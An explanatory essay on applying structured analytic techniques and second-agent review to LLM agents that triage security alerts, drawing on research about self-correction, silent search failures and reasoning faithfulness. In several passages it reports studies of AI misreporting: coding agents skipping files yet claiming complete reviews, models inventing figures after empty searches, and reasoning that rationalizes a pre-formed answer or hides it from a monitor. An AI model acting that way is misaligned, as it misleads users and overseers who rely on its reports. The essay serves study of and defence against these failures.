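An assumption can fail by accident or because an attacker arranged it. The central finding of Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, a study of military deception, is that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. An investigator who already suspects group B will probably examine a ransom note that points to group B less closely than a record that points elsewhere. The check should therefore cover the evidence that fits the leading hypothesis as well as the evidence that contradicts it.

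The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* outlines four checklists by Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst. They cover the adversary's motive, opportunity and means; its past practices; how easily someone could manipulate the sources; and the evaluation of the evidence. Heuer also wanted analysts to consider what an adversary would have to give up to carry out a deception, and suggested adding a scale to the matrix for how easily someone could fake each item. For a cyber investigation, the most useful questions are who controlled the record and what it would take to forge it.

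| Row | Who could fake it | What it would take | Where to look for an independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2, wording of the note | Anyone who has seen one of group B's notes | Copying some text | The website that the note links to |
| R3, three weeks in the network | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine that keeps the log | Adding or backdating entries | Copies that the machine sent elsewhere at the time |
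| R4, no data stolen | Anyone able to delete traffic logs or avoid the monitored part of the network | Knowing what the company monitors | The internet provider's traffic figures |

R3 is the only row that counts against H3, the hypothesis that the dismissed administrator was responsible. But the administrator may have run the machine that keeps the log. If so, they were the person best placed to forge the record that clears them. Without R3, the probability of H3 rises from 7% to 23%, and H3 ties with H2 and H4 for first place on a simple count of inconsistencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns against leaving deception to a separate review. R3 is an example of why, since an investigator can most easily establish who could alter a log while recording where it came from.

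In *Muddying the Tracks* (2026), the security company Rapid7 describes an intrusion it investigated that looked like the work of Chaos, a criminal group that rents out its ransomware. The attackers emailed employees to demand a ransom and later published stolen data on Chaos's website, and the victim confirmed that the data was real. But the attackers never encrypted any files. They also told the victim to look for a note with login details on the desktop, but Rapid7 searched every machine and didn't find one.

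The malware carried a digital signature in the name of "Donald Gay", which earlier investigations had tied to MuddyWater, a group affiliated with Iran's intelligence ministry. One of the malware's control servers also had links to MuddyWater. Rapid7 concluded with moderate confidence that MuddyWater was behind the attack and had used the Chaos name as cover.

The difficulty of forging each piece of evidence partly supports that ranking. Anyone can write "Chaos" in an email, while signing a program with someone else's certificate requires access to the owner's signing key or account. But publishing on Chaos's website also requires access, so the connection to Chaos went beyond the use of its name. The same evidence could also fit a MuddyWater member earning money on the side, and some criminals extort victims with stolen data alone, so moderate confidence seems about right. A matrix that listed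 only criminal gangs would have left out Rapid7's explanation, no matter how many rows the investigator removed.

A language model can help by finding signs of careless forgery, such as entries out of order or a gap in the numbering. It can't establish from the log alone that a clean-looking log is genuine. Suppose a real login produces a certain line, and an intruder with full control of the machine types exactly the same line. The text is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and reading it more carefully doesn't change the odds. The ledger's hash chain doesn't help, because the intruder forged the line before anyone collected the log.

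The ledger entry for the foreign login in the stolen-files case read "gateway shows no sign of tampering". A gateway would also look that way if a skilled intruder had cleaned it up. Unless the entry cites a copy of the log on a machine that the intruder could not reach, the assumption should stay marked as unsupported. If the agent can't find such a copy, the final report should state the limitation beside the judgement it affects. For the ransomware victim, the judgement might read "Group A is unlikely, provided that the traffic logs did not miss a theft of data."

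## Challenging the verdict with a second agent

Devil's advocacy means arguing against a verdict itself, rather than testing its premises as in a key assumptions check. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official argued against each candidate for sainthood. *Devil’s Advocacy*, a practitioner's notes on the technique, describes how an intelligence analyst sets out the prevailing judgement with its assumptions and evidence, then builds the best possible case for an alternative. In an agent workflow, a second model call (the challenger) does this after the first agent reaches a verdict.

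Intelligence managers have had doubts about the technique. *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how CIA director William Colby asked for a built-in challenge after US agencies failed to foresee the October 1973 war. His staff interviewed senior managers, most of whom opposed a formal devil's advocate. One objection was that people who know they are playing a role drift towards extreme positions. Managers also disagreed about whether the challenge should come before or after drafting, and the proposal never led to a decision.

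The objection about role-playing also applies to software. If the first agent is right 96% of the time, a challenger that always disagrees with it is wrong 96% of the time, so a useful challenger must be able to agree.

### What the challenger sees

| The challenger sees | What it can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Reach its own verdict, which code can compare with the first | It may never examine the weak point in the first agent's argument |
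| The evidence and the verdict | Check whether the cited items support the verdict | Knowing the verdict may colour its reading of the evidence |
| The evidence, the verdict and the first agent's reasoning | Find the step that went wrong | It may accept the framing that caused the mistake |

In same-context review, a model checks its own conclusion with its earlier reasoning still in its context. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave errors in their own output that they would correct if the same errors came from an outside source. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

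Running the second agent in a fresh session hides the earlier reasoning from it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, documentation and presentation scripts, then had the same model review them in four ways. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors the reviewer found with the share of its reported errors that were real.

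| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the text | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the text and the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh review given only the text was reliably better than a second review in the same session. Its lead over a single self-review could be due to chance. Song originally reported a clear advantage over self-review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records. All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

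A challenger can also look up evidence itself. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested this on cases in which an agent's claims didn't match the system's actual state. It scored each verifier by its detection rate on faulty cases minus its false-alarm rate on clean ones. A verifier that queried the record of the agent's actions scored 0.90. Two others received the whole record in their prompts and scored −0.27 and −0.94, so they flagged clean cases more often than faulty ones.

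### Five methods on the same alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests review on security alerts. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity from a simulated company through Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system. In that time an intruder scans a web server for hidden directories and WordPress flaws, and later gains administrator rights. The system under test receives one alert, searches the surrounding records, and either escalates it to an analyst or dismisses it. The sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

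The researchers ran five common methods with the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 40% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 54% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 51% |
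| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 70% |

Even the best method missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Direct-Prompt also used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used the most, about 33,000, and had the worst F1 score.

The last two methods include a same-context review, and the researchers compared the decisions before and after it.

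| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Right decisions broken | 79 | 132 |
| F1 before review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

Most alerts are harmless and easy to dismiss, so about 90% of the decisions were right before the review. Reversing the same number of decisions at random would have corrected about 9 errors for Self-Refine and 15 for Chain-of-Verification. The reviews were better than chance at choosing which decisions to change, but they changed far too many.

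The two reviews also erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine turned 73 dismissals into escalations and raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. A builder therefore can't fix same-context review just by telling the model to be more suspicious or less suspicious. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record, so it was reinterpreting evidence it had already read.

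*MatSciBench* (2025) found a milder version of this in materials science, where five models without a thinking stage made 342 answers worse and 233 better when they tried to correct their own work.

### When a search returns nothing

Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when none of their searches returned a record, and the fifth, Direct-Prompt, dismissed 80%. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of these alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record.

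Across the five methods, about a fifth of the investigations found nothing, whether the alert was harmless or part of the attack. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, so an empty search was almost no evidence either way and gave little reason to dismiss an alert. Of the 602 missed attacks, 211 followed investigations that had found nothing. The study can't prove that the empty results caused those dismissals, since some attack alerts may simply be harder to investigate.

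A search can fail silently. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, queried a commercial database of business contacts for people whose seniority was "vp" and got 28,417 results. The same query with "vice_president" returned zero, with no error message. A log search could fail in the same way if an agent searches for "m.keller" and the log stores "mkeller".

The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks with such databases. In the 94 runs that ended on an empty result, the models tried another value only 11 times and never recovered the data. In 41% of the runs they told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Listing the permitted values in the tool's schema cut failures on the worst field from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The researchers work for the company whose service they used for the tests, although the results are unfavorable to the databases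 sold through it.

A tool can also report that a search has failed. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the answers to trivia questions from a search index. An ordinary search tool would return irrelevant passages, but theirs returned a message that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information. The share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer rose from 23% to 97% for two Qwen3 models and from 28% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the message, and an instruction in the system prompt worked better for them. A company's logs wouldn't be in a model's memory, so these two might behave differently in an investigation.

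Code can check whether an agent has searched enough to claim that something is absent. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) lists the places the agent must search first and compares that list with the record of the agent's searches. In one case, two language-model judges gave a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1. GroundEval gave it zero because the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

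For alerts, a similar rule could reject a dismissal unless the agent has:

1. searched every source on a list for that type of alert;
2. repeated each empty search without its narrowest filter, to confirm that the log covers that machine and period;
3. cited a ledger entry that explains the activity, such as the scanner's schedule.

An alert that fails the third condition would go to an analyst. For common alerts, this would take a lot of analysts' time, so a SOC might apply the rule only where a missed attack would do serious damage.

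### How AIDA separates the roles

The researchers behind ALERT-BENCH designed a system called AIDA to fix these problems. It divides an investigation among three model roles and a piece of ordinary code:

1. The Strategist chooses up to five searches per round. The code, called the Executor, runs them and records each result in an append-only ledger as records found, no match or a failed search.
2. The Strategist commits to a thesis that the alert is either a real attack or a false alarm. It cites the ledger entries that support the thesis and gives a confidence. If it uses up its searches first, it has to commit on its next turn.
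3. The Adversary receives the alert, the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It can point to evidence that contradicts the thesis or name missing evidence that might change it. Its prompt also allows it to agree.
4. The Judge reads the thesis, the challenge and the evidence. It either decides or sends the Strategist back for specific evidence, for up to three rounds.

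Because nobody can overwrite the ledger, a reader can see what the Strategist concluded before the challenge.

The Judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because analysts might never look at a dismissed alert again. The protocol requires either positive evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete investigation before dismissal. The Judge's prompt loosens the second condition, allowing dismissal if the alert itself shows no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or anomalous behaviour. An alert about a login with a stolen password could meet that looser condition.

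In one example, the alert was a successful email login. The Strategist found seven logins to the account within three minutes and was 95% confident of an attack. The Adversary replied that there were no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA's F1 score was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that were part of the attack. It made more than twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one (4.8 against 2.3). It used about 34,000 tokens and cost roughly 11 cents per alert.

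The challenge and judgement contributed less to this than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and each reversal removed a false alarm, reducing the total from 43 in the Strategist's original theses to 12. Missed attacks stayed at seven. The Adversary rated the strength of its own challenge at 0.2 or less in all seven cases, so it effectively agreed with every wrong dismissal. The Judge never asked for a second round, so the option to request missing evidence had no effect with this model.

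To separate the effects of the roles, the researchers removed them in turn on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack.

| Roles | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

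Only removing the Judge caused a statistically clear loss relative to the full system. An agent that argues against a verdict should therefore probably not also make the final decision. The Adversary added 0.006 to F1, which could easily be chance, and more than doubled token use. A builder with a limited budget could start with a separate judge and add a challenger only if tests on local cases justify the cost.

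None of these variants shows the Adversary the Strategist's private reasoning, so the experiment can't establish whether hiding that reasoning helps.

### What a two-rule filter would score

Wazuh labels each alert with the rule that triggered it. In this sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules for web-server errors, and no harmless alert came from either. A filter that escalated those two rules and dismissed everything else would catch 220 attack alerts, miss 5 and raise no false alarms:

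F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed) = 440 / 445 ≈ 0.99

That is better than AIDA's 0.958, and the filter doesn't use a language model. The comparison isn't fair, because someone would have to know the answers to choose the filter's rules. But the filter's score means the sample hardly tests whether a system can tell an attack from harmless activity that triggers the same rule. The sample lacks cases like the European SOC's vulnerability scanner. A company that scans its own web server would get many of these errors, and a system that escalates every scan would send them all to an analyst.

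AIDA's instructions also fit this sample well. The Strategist is told that for reconnaissance and scanning, the alert's content may be the only signal, and that signs of an attacker's tools are enough to escalate. The other methods may have missed many alerts because they applied a different standard for whether a failed scan deserves an analyst's time. The study doesn't report testing the five methods with this instruction. The Strategist, which had the instruction, reached 0.917 on its own on the smaller subset.

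AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the two kinds of web scanning, but only one of the other five attack alerts. It missed all three from service scanning and one of the two from the intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but a defender would care more about missing an intruder gaining administrator rights than about missing another scan.

The comparison with the five methods covers only this scenario, and the researchers tuned AIDA on 170 other alerts from it. They also ran AIDA alone on a second scenario with more varied attacks, where it scored 0.927 on 337 alerts, about 20 of them from the attack. Both scenarios come from a collection that, according to *DeepChronos* (2026), consists of synthetic data from test networks in 2022. Better data are hard to find. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), which required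 a data set with many real and many false alerts, reports finding only the one built on this collection.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may review their own work better. AIDA's results depended heavily on the model. Across five open-weight models tested on the 300-alert subset, F1 ranged from 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 for Qwen3.5 9B.

The two-rule filter weakens the self-review findings less, because they compare the same method's decisions on the same alerts before and after review. A different mix of alerts would still change the exact numbers.

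### Committing to a verdict and delaying judgement

AIDA requires a verdict before the challenge, whereas *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns against picking a favourite first. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a later chapter of the same book, Heuer tells analysts to suspend judgement while they gather information on each hypothesis. He writes that an impression takes very little evidence to form and is hard to change.

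The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because AIDA's Strategist is supposed to commit to a verdict after it has searched. A fixed verdict with cited evidence is easier to challenge than one that shifts with each question. But the Strategist can still favour a verdict after its first search and choose later searches to support it. The Adversary can't run searches, so it has to work from the evidence the Strategist selected. The only missed attack in AIDA's second scenario followed this pattern. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert.

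ACH can supply what this design lacks by having the agent search for evidence on every hypothesis and fill in the matrix before anyone chooses one. The committed verdict would then come from the calculated ranking. The challenger would receive the matrix and the ledger, and concentrate on the rows that distinguish the leading hypotheses. It could also run a few searches. Nobody has published a test of this combination on security alerts.

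Heuer also cautions in his chapter that systematically developing an alternative hypothesis usually makes it seem more likely. The judge should therefore not treat a fluent case for the other side as evidence in itself, and should check which ledger entries the challenger used that the first agent had ignored or misread.

### Tools that critique their own work

Many analytic tools rely on self-critique, including the self-correction layers of *Structured Analysis Skill*. The results for Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification don't show that every such layer does harm. A model has a definite standard to apply when it checks whether it filled in every section of a template, but it may have no new information to use when it reviews whether its verdict was right.

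A builder can keep the review but limit what it can change. For example, code could accept a new verdict only if the review has added a record to the ledger. That rule would have blocked 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, including at least 58 of the 79 that overturned a correct decision. It would also have blocked at most 16 repairs. When a review finds that the first agent misread an existing record, the code could send the alert to a separate judge instead of changing the verdict.

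The reviewer should also report what it checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. If the reviewer has to list the ledger entries it opened, code can compare that list with the tool's log and reject a review that skipped the decisive entries.

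## Whether models reason to a verdict or justify one already reached

A reviewer can check whether the cited evidence supports a verdict, but can less easily tell whether the model used that evidence to reach it. The model may instead have reached the verdict first and written the reasons afterwards, which is called rationalization. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

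### Three failures

An early opinion does no harm if it doesn't affect how the model rates the evidence and the verdict follows from the ratings. The process can go wrong in three ways. In the ransomware case, the evidence fits an unrelated criminal using group B's leaked software as well as it fits group B itself. Suppose the model favours group B from the start because its training data contain many reports about that group.

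1. The model bends the ratings to fit the verdict. It marks the ransom note's wording as inconsistent with the unrelated criminal, on the grounds that such a person would write a new note, when the note probably came with the software. That one false premise breaks the tie. The code adds up the ratings correctly and group B ranks first.
2. The verdict doesn't follow from honest ratings. The two columns are identical, but the report names group B anyway.
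3. The matrix plays no part in the verdict. Suppose the investigator learns that the note links to a website only group B controls. Group B now ranks first, and the report names it. But the model would have named group B whatever the cells contained.

A reader can find a skewed rating by checking it against the evidence, and can catch an unsupported verdict by comparing it with the totals. The third failure may leave no trace in the finished report. Having code calculate the ranking and requiring the report to follow it prevents the second and third failures, but not the first, because the code adds up skewed ratings like any others.

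Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how often these failures occur when a language model fills in an ACH matrix. The benchmark by Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether a matrix determined a verdict. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes an attribution task called "evidence weighting", in which a model writes a short justification. The score depends on how much wording it shares with a reference text, so a model that chose the culprit first could score as well as one that weighed the evidence.

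*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, by Dhami, Belton and colleagues, reports a controlled experiment with 161 people. Participants who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of the usual ACH layout, were significantly less likely to show confirmation bias. It is unknown whether layout affects models in the same way. The evidence on models comes from other tasks, so applying it to a hypothesis matrix is an inference.

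### The first doubts about written reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reviews work that cast doubt on this reasoning. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models could justify biased answers with convincing but misleading reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to models' reasoning or cut it short, and found that larger models sometimes ignored the reasoning when answering.

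In 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues found that models rationalized even when no bias had been planted. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models leaned systematically towards particular answers and wrote arguments to match. These experiments all relied on what models wrote, but more recent ones also examine the calculations inside the model.

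### Answers that researchers can read before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes as it processes text, at the last point before it began to reason. For each model and task, they averaged the states that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

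direction = average state before "yes" − average state before "no"

They then predicted each model's answer to a new question from how closely the model's state matched this direction. The table gives averages over the five models. Prediction quality is the chance that the method ranks a question the model will answer "yes" above one it will answer "no", so guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Prediction quality | Accuracy gained by reasoning, in points | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
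|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 99.6% | 1.2 | 68% |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 99.6% | −0.2 | 18% |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 91% | 9.4 | 36% |
| Deducing an order from clues | 75% | 9.7 | 32% |

On the first two tasks, the model's answer was almost fully predictable before it wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning hardly improved accuracy. The answer was least predictable on deduction, where reasoning helped most.

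The last column shows what happened when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a version that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, this changed most answers, even though they had been predictable from the start. A model can therefore strongly favour one answer at first and still switch when the reasoning it is given implies the opposite.

To find out whether the early state influenced the answer, the researchers added a multiple of the "yes" direction to the model's state at every step of its writing, or subtracted it to push towards "no". This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than equally large changes in random directions.

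The reasoning behind the reversed answers went wrong in two ways. Sometimes the model invented a false premise, as when it defended an implausible sports sentence by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times its premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. In a question about a fruit stand, one model repeated the fact that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement that they were cheapest implausible.

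These resemble the first two failures in a matrix. A false premise could produce a bent rating, and a conclusion that doesn't follow from true premises is like a verdict that contradicts its own totals. The two kinds of error often occurred together. When the researchers reclassified 200 of the reversed answers to check the consistency of the model that graded them, its original labels were:

| Reasoning | Number of answers |
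|---|---|
| False premise, conclusion follows | 47 |
| True premises, conclusion doesn't follow | 40 |
| False premise, and conclusion doesn't follow | 108 |
| No fault found | 5 |

The combined errors became more common as the researchers pushed the model harder, so some of them probably reflect damage to its ability to reason. The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer and may have changed that answer directly. The experiment shows what these models can write when something forces a conclusion on them, but not how often they write this way unprompted.

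An investigating agent also has to decide when to search. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the decision to call a tool in two reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. Predictions of that decision made before any thinking scored above 90% for both models on both benchmarks. These early predictions matched the ones made at the end of the thinking more than 80% of the time.

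The strongest push tested on the internal state reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The model normally replied that it could not play music. After the push, its reasoning still included this problem but explained it away, and the model set the volume to 100.

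Choosing whether to search again is a similar decision. An agent may therefore already be inclined to stop investigating when it writes that the evidence is sufficient, although nobody has tested this on security cases. Other reasoning models may behave differently. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, their method predicted answers well only on the anachronism task, and steering the model's internal state had almost no effect on any task.

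### Reasoning written towards a visible answer

Sometimes the prompt already contains the answer. This is common when developers prepare training data. They have questions with good answers but no reasoning to connect them, so they give a model both and ask it to write the steps in between. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the visible answer shaped those steps.

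They used three measures. The first was how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. The second, which they call trajectory anchoring, was how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next piece of text:

anchoring = average of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

The third was how much easier the answer was to predict from the finished reasoning. The researchers scaled all three so that a low score means the reasoning resembles reasoning written without the answer, and a high score means it resembles the answer itself.

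| Instruction to the model | Shared words | Trajectory anchoring | Predictability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to get from the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with stronger wording and threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a plan without the answer's content, then follow it | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

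Telling the model to hide the answer made its reasoning look slightly more independent but increased the answer's influence on the writing. Peng and colleagues compare this with telling people not to think of a white bear, which requires them to keep checking whether they are thinking of one. The measurements fit that explanation but don't test it. The other two measures didn't rise, and an instruction not to reveal an answer differs from an instruction to ignore it. The result gives reason to doubt that either instruction would work, but it doesn't prove that both backfire.

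The plan in the last row is a list of labelled steps, such as planning, retrieval, inference and evaluation. Each step briefly describes what to do without giving the result, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the plan. This reduced all three measures, even though the answer stayed visible throughout.

Reasoning written towards an answer also made poor training material. Qwen3-8B solved 70% of the problems in a mathematics competition before training and 33% after training on reasoning from the first instruction. The score after training was 40% with the plan and 44% when a specially trained model wrote the plans. The training questions contained little comparable mathematics, which probably caused part of the drop under every method.

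A security company with many closed cases could easily create the same problem by giving a model the culprit and asking for the matrix an investigator would have filled in. The ratings may then depend on knowing the culprit, and a model trained on those matrices could do worse on open cases. This is an inference from results on mathematics and general questions. If it holds, removing the verdict from the prompt should work better than telling the model to ignore it, and a fixed sequence of steps should help where the verdict has to stay.

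A prompt can also suggest an answer without stating it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on synthetic data with a known correct conclusion. The models most likely to reach that conclusion under neutral conditions often changed their conclusions most when pushed in a particular direction. A builder who chooses a model for its accuracy may therefore get one that is easily swayed toward the suspect a client prefers.

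### Contrary evidence that leaves the answer unchanged

New evidence often arrives after a model has stated a view. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether nine models revise their answers when this happens, running one of them both with and without extended thinking. The tests used made-up words so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. For example, a conversation might state that kitylus normally glow and that a certain object is a kitylu, then ask whether the object glows. The model should answer yes, then change its answer if the next message says that this object is an exception.

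After each new fact, the researchers repeated the question. They looked at cases where the model's previous answer had been yes, and compared its accuracy after supporting evidence with its accuracy after contrary evidence:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after contrary evidence

The table gives the gap in percentage points for seven of the ten configurations. The first column covers general rules with exceptions, as in the example. The second covers properties that members of a category inherit from it unless something blocks them.

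| Model | Rules with exceptions | Classifications |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |

On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 responded correctly to contrary evidence only 3.5% of the time. The gap between its accuracy on supporting and contrary evidence doesn't show why, because a model that always repeated its previous answer would have a gap of 100 points without favouring any belief.

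For rules with exceptions, the researchers also asked the models whether each fact strengthened or weakened the hypothesis. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the contrary facts as weakening it, but gave the right new answer in only 20% of those cases. Llama 3.1 70B scored 85% and 15%. The equivalent in a matrix would be correctly marking evidence as inconsistent (I) but leaving the verdict unchanged, which is the second failure.

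These figures overstate how reliable the labels were, because the model gave each label after answering the main question. When the researchers asked for the label first, Gemma 4 31B recognised 26% of the contrary facts, down from 97%. Qwen3-32B fell from 80% to 41%, and its bias gap grew from 67 to 82 points. ACH also puts ratings before the verdict, so that order doesn't guarantee accurate ratings. But a cell rating is a different judgement, of how expected the evidence would be under the hypothesis, and order may affect it differently.

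Extended thinking nearly eliminated the gap for Qwen3-32B, but it doesn't always work. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a gap of 67 points on rules with exceptions.

### Verdicts that survive a changed checklist

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a hypothesis matrix. Its tasks each use a fixed rule to turn an intermediate structure into an answer. In a chemistry task, the model marks the entries of a grading checklist true or false, and their weights add up to a grade. In a fact-checking task, it answers yes-or-no questions whose answers together imply a verdict. In a programming task, it lists the value of each variable as a short program runs and then gives the output.

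The researchers first checked whether the model's answer followed from its own structure. They then edited the structure to imply a different answer and asked again. In each pair of figures below, the first is how often the answer matched the original structure, and the second is how often the model's answers matched the structure both before and after the edit.

| Model | Chemistry grading | Fact-checking | Program output |
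|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63% → 52% | 72% → 31% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% → 75% | 85% → 50% | 66% → 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% → 70% | 45% → 10% | 74% → 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% → 64% | 81% → 59% | 60% → 43% |

The edits mattered most in chemistry, where the model needs the checklist to work out the grade, and less where it could recall facts about a claim or read the program itself. A hypothesis matrix could work like either task. The model may need the matrix's ratings when the evidence is twenty unfamiliar log entries, but it may recognise the suspected group without them if the evidence names a famous piece of malware. The third failure would then be most likely in well-publicised cases, though this is an inference from checklists to matrices.

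Models also generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. If the same happens with matrices, an analyst who fixes a bad rating can't assume that the model will change its verdict.

Stronger instructions had mixed results. One prompt told the model to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". For Qwen3 8B, this raised the second chemistry figure from 52% to 63% but lowered the fact-checking one from 31% to 21%. Further training on examples that followed the edits raised the chemistry figure to 73%. In fact-checking, the training raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the model followed the edits no more often than before.

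The model did much better when it only had to pass the checklist to a tool that computed the answer. In most configurations, the share of consistent answers then fell by less than three percentage points after an edit. This supports leaving a matrix's arithmetic to code, but it is weak evidence of how the model would reason on its own, because the tool does the step at which the model had failed.

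Some of the models' resistance was reasonable, because an edited checklist can contradict the claim or program in the same prompt. A model that keeps the correct answer in that case has ignored a falsehood. Cox and colleagues raise the same issue about Lanham's planted mistakes. The models tested were also open, and Qwen3's reasoning mode was switched off, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

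### When the written reasoning changes the answer

On harder questions, models often reach the answer while they reason. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) compared two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall and on graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

The researchers predicted the model's final answer at successive points in its reasoning. One method read the model's internal state, another stopped the model and made it answer at once, and a third used a separate language model, the monitor, which saw only the reasoning so far. If the internal state reveals an answer before the monitor can find it, the model has reached a decision that its written reasoning doesn't show. The researchers call such reasoning performative.

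On the recall questions, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The table shows the difference between how the internal prediction's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means the text kept pace with the internal state.

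| Model | Recall questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Stopping the models once their internal prediction was confident shortened their answers by up to 80% on recall questions but only 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy. Models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in answers where their internal prediction also shifted substantially, so these reversals seem to reflect real uncertainty. The evidence was mixed on whether the reversals and the shifts happened at the same moment.

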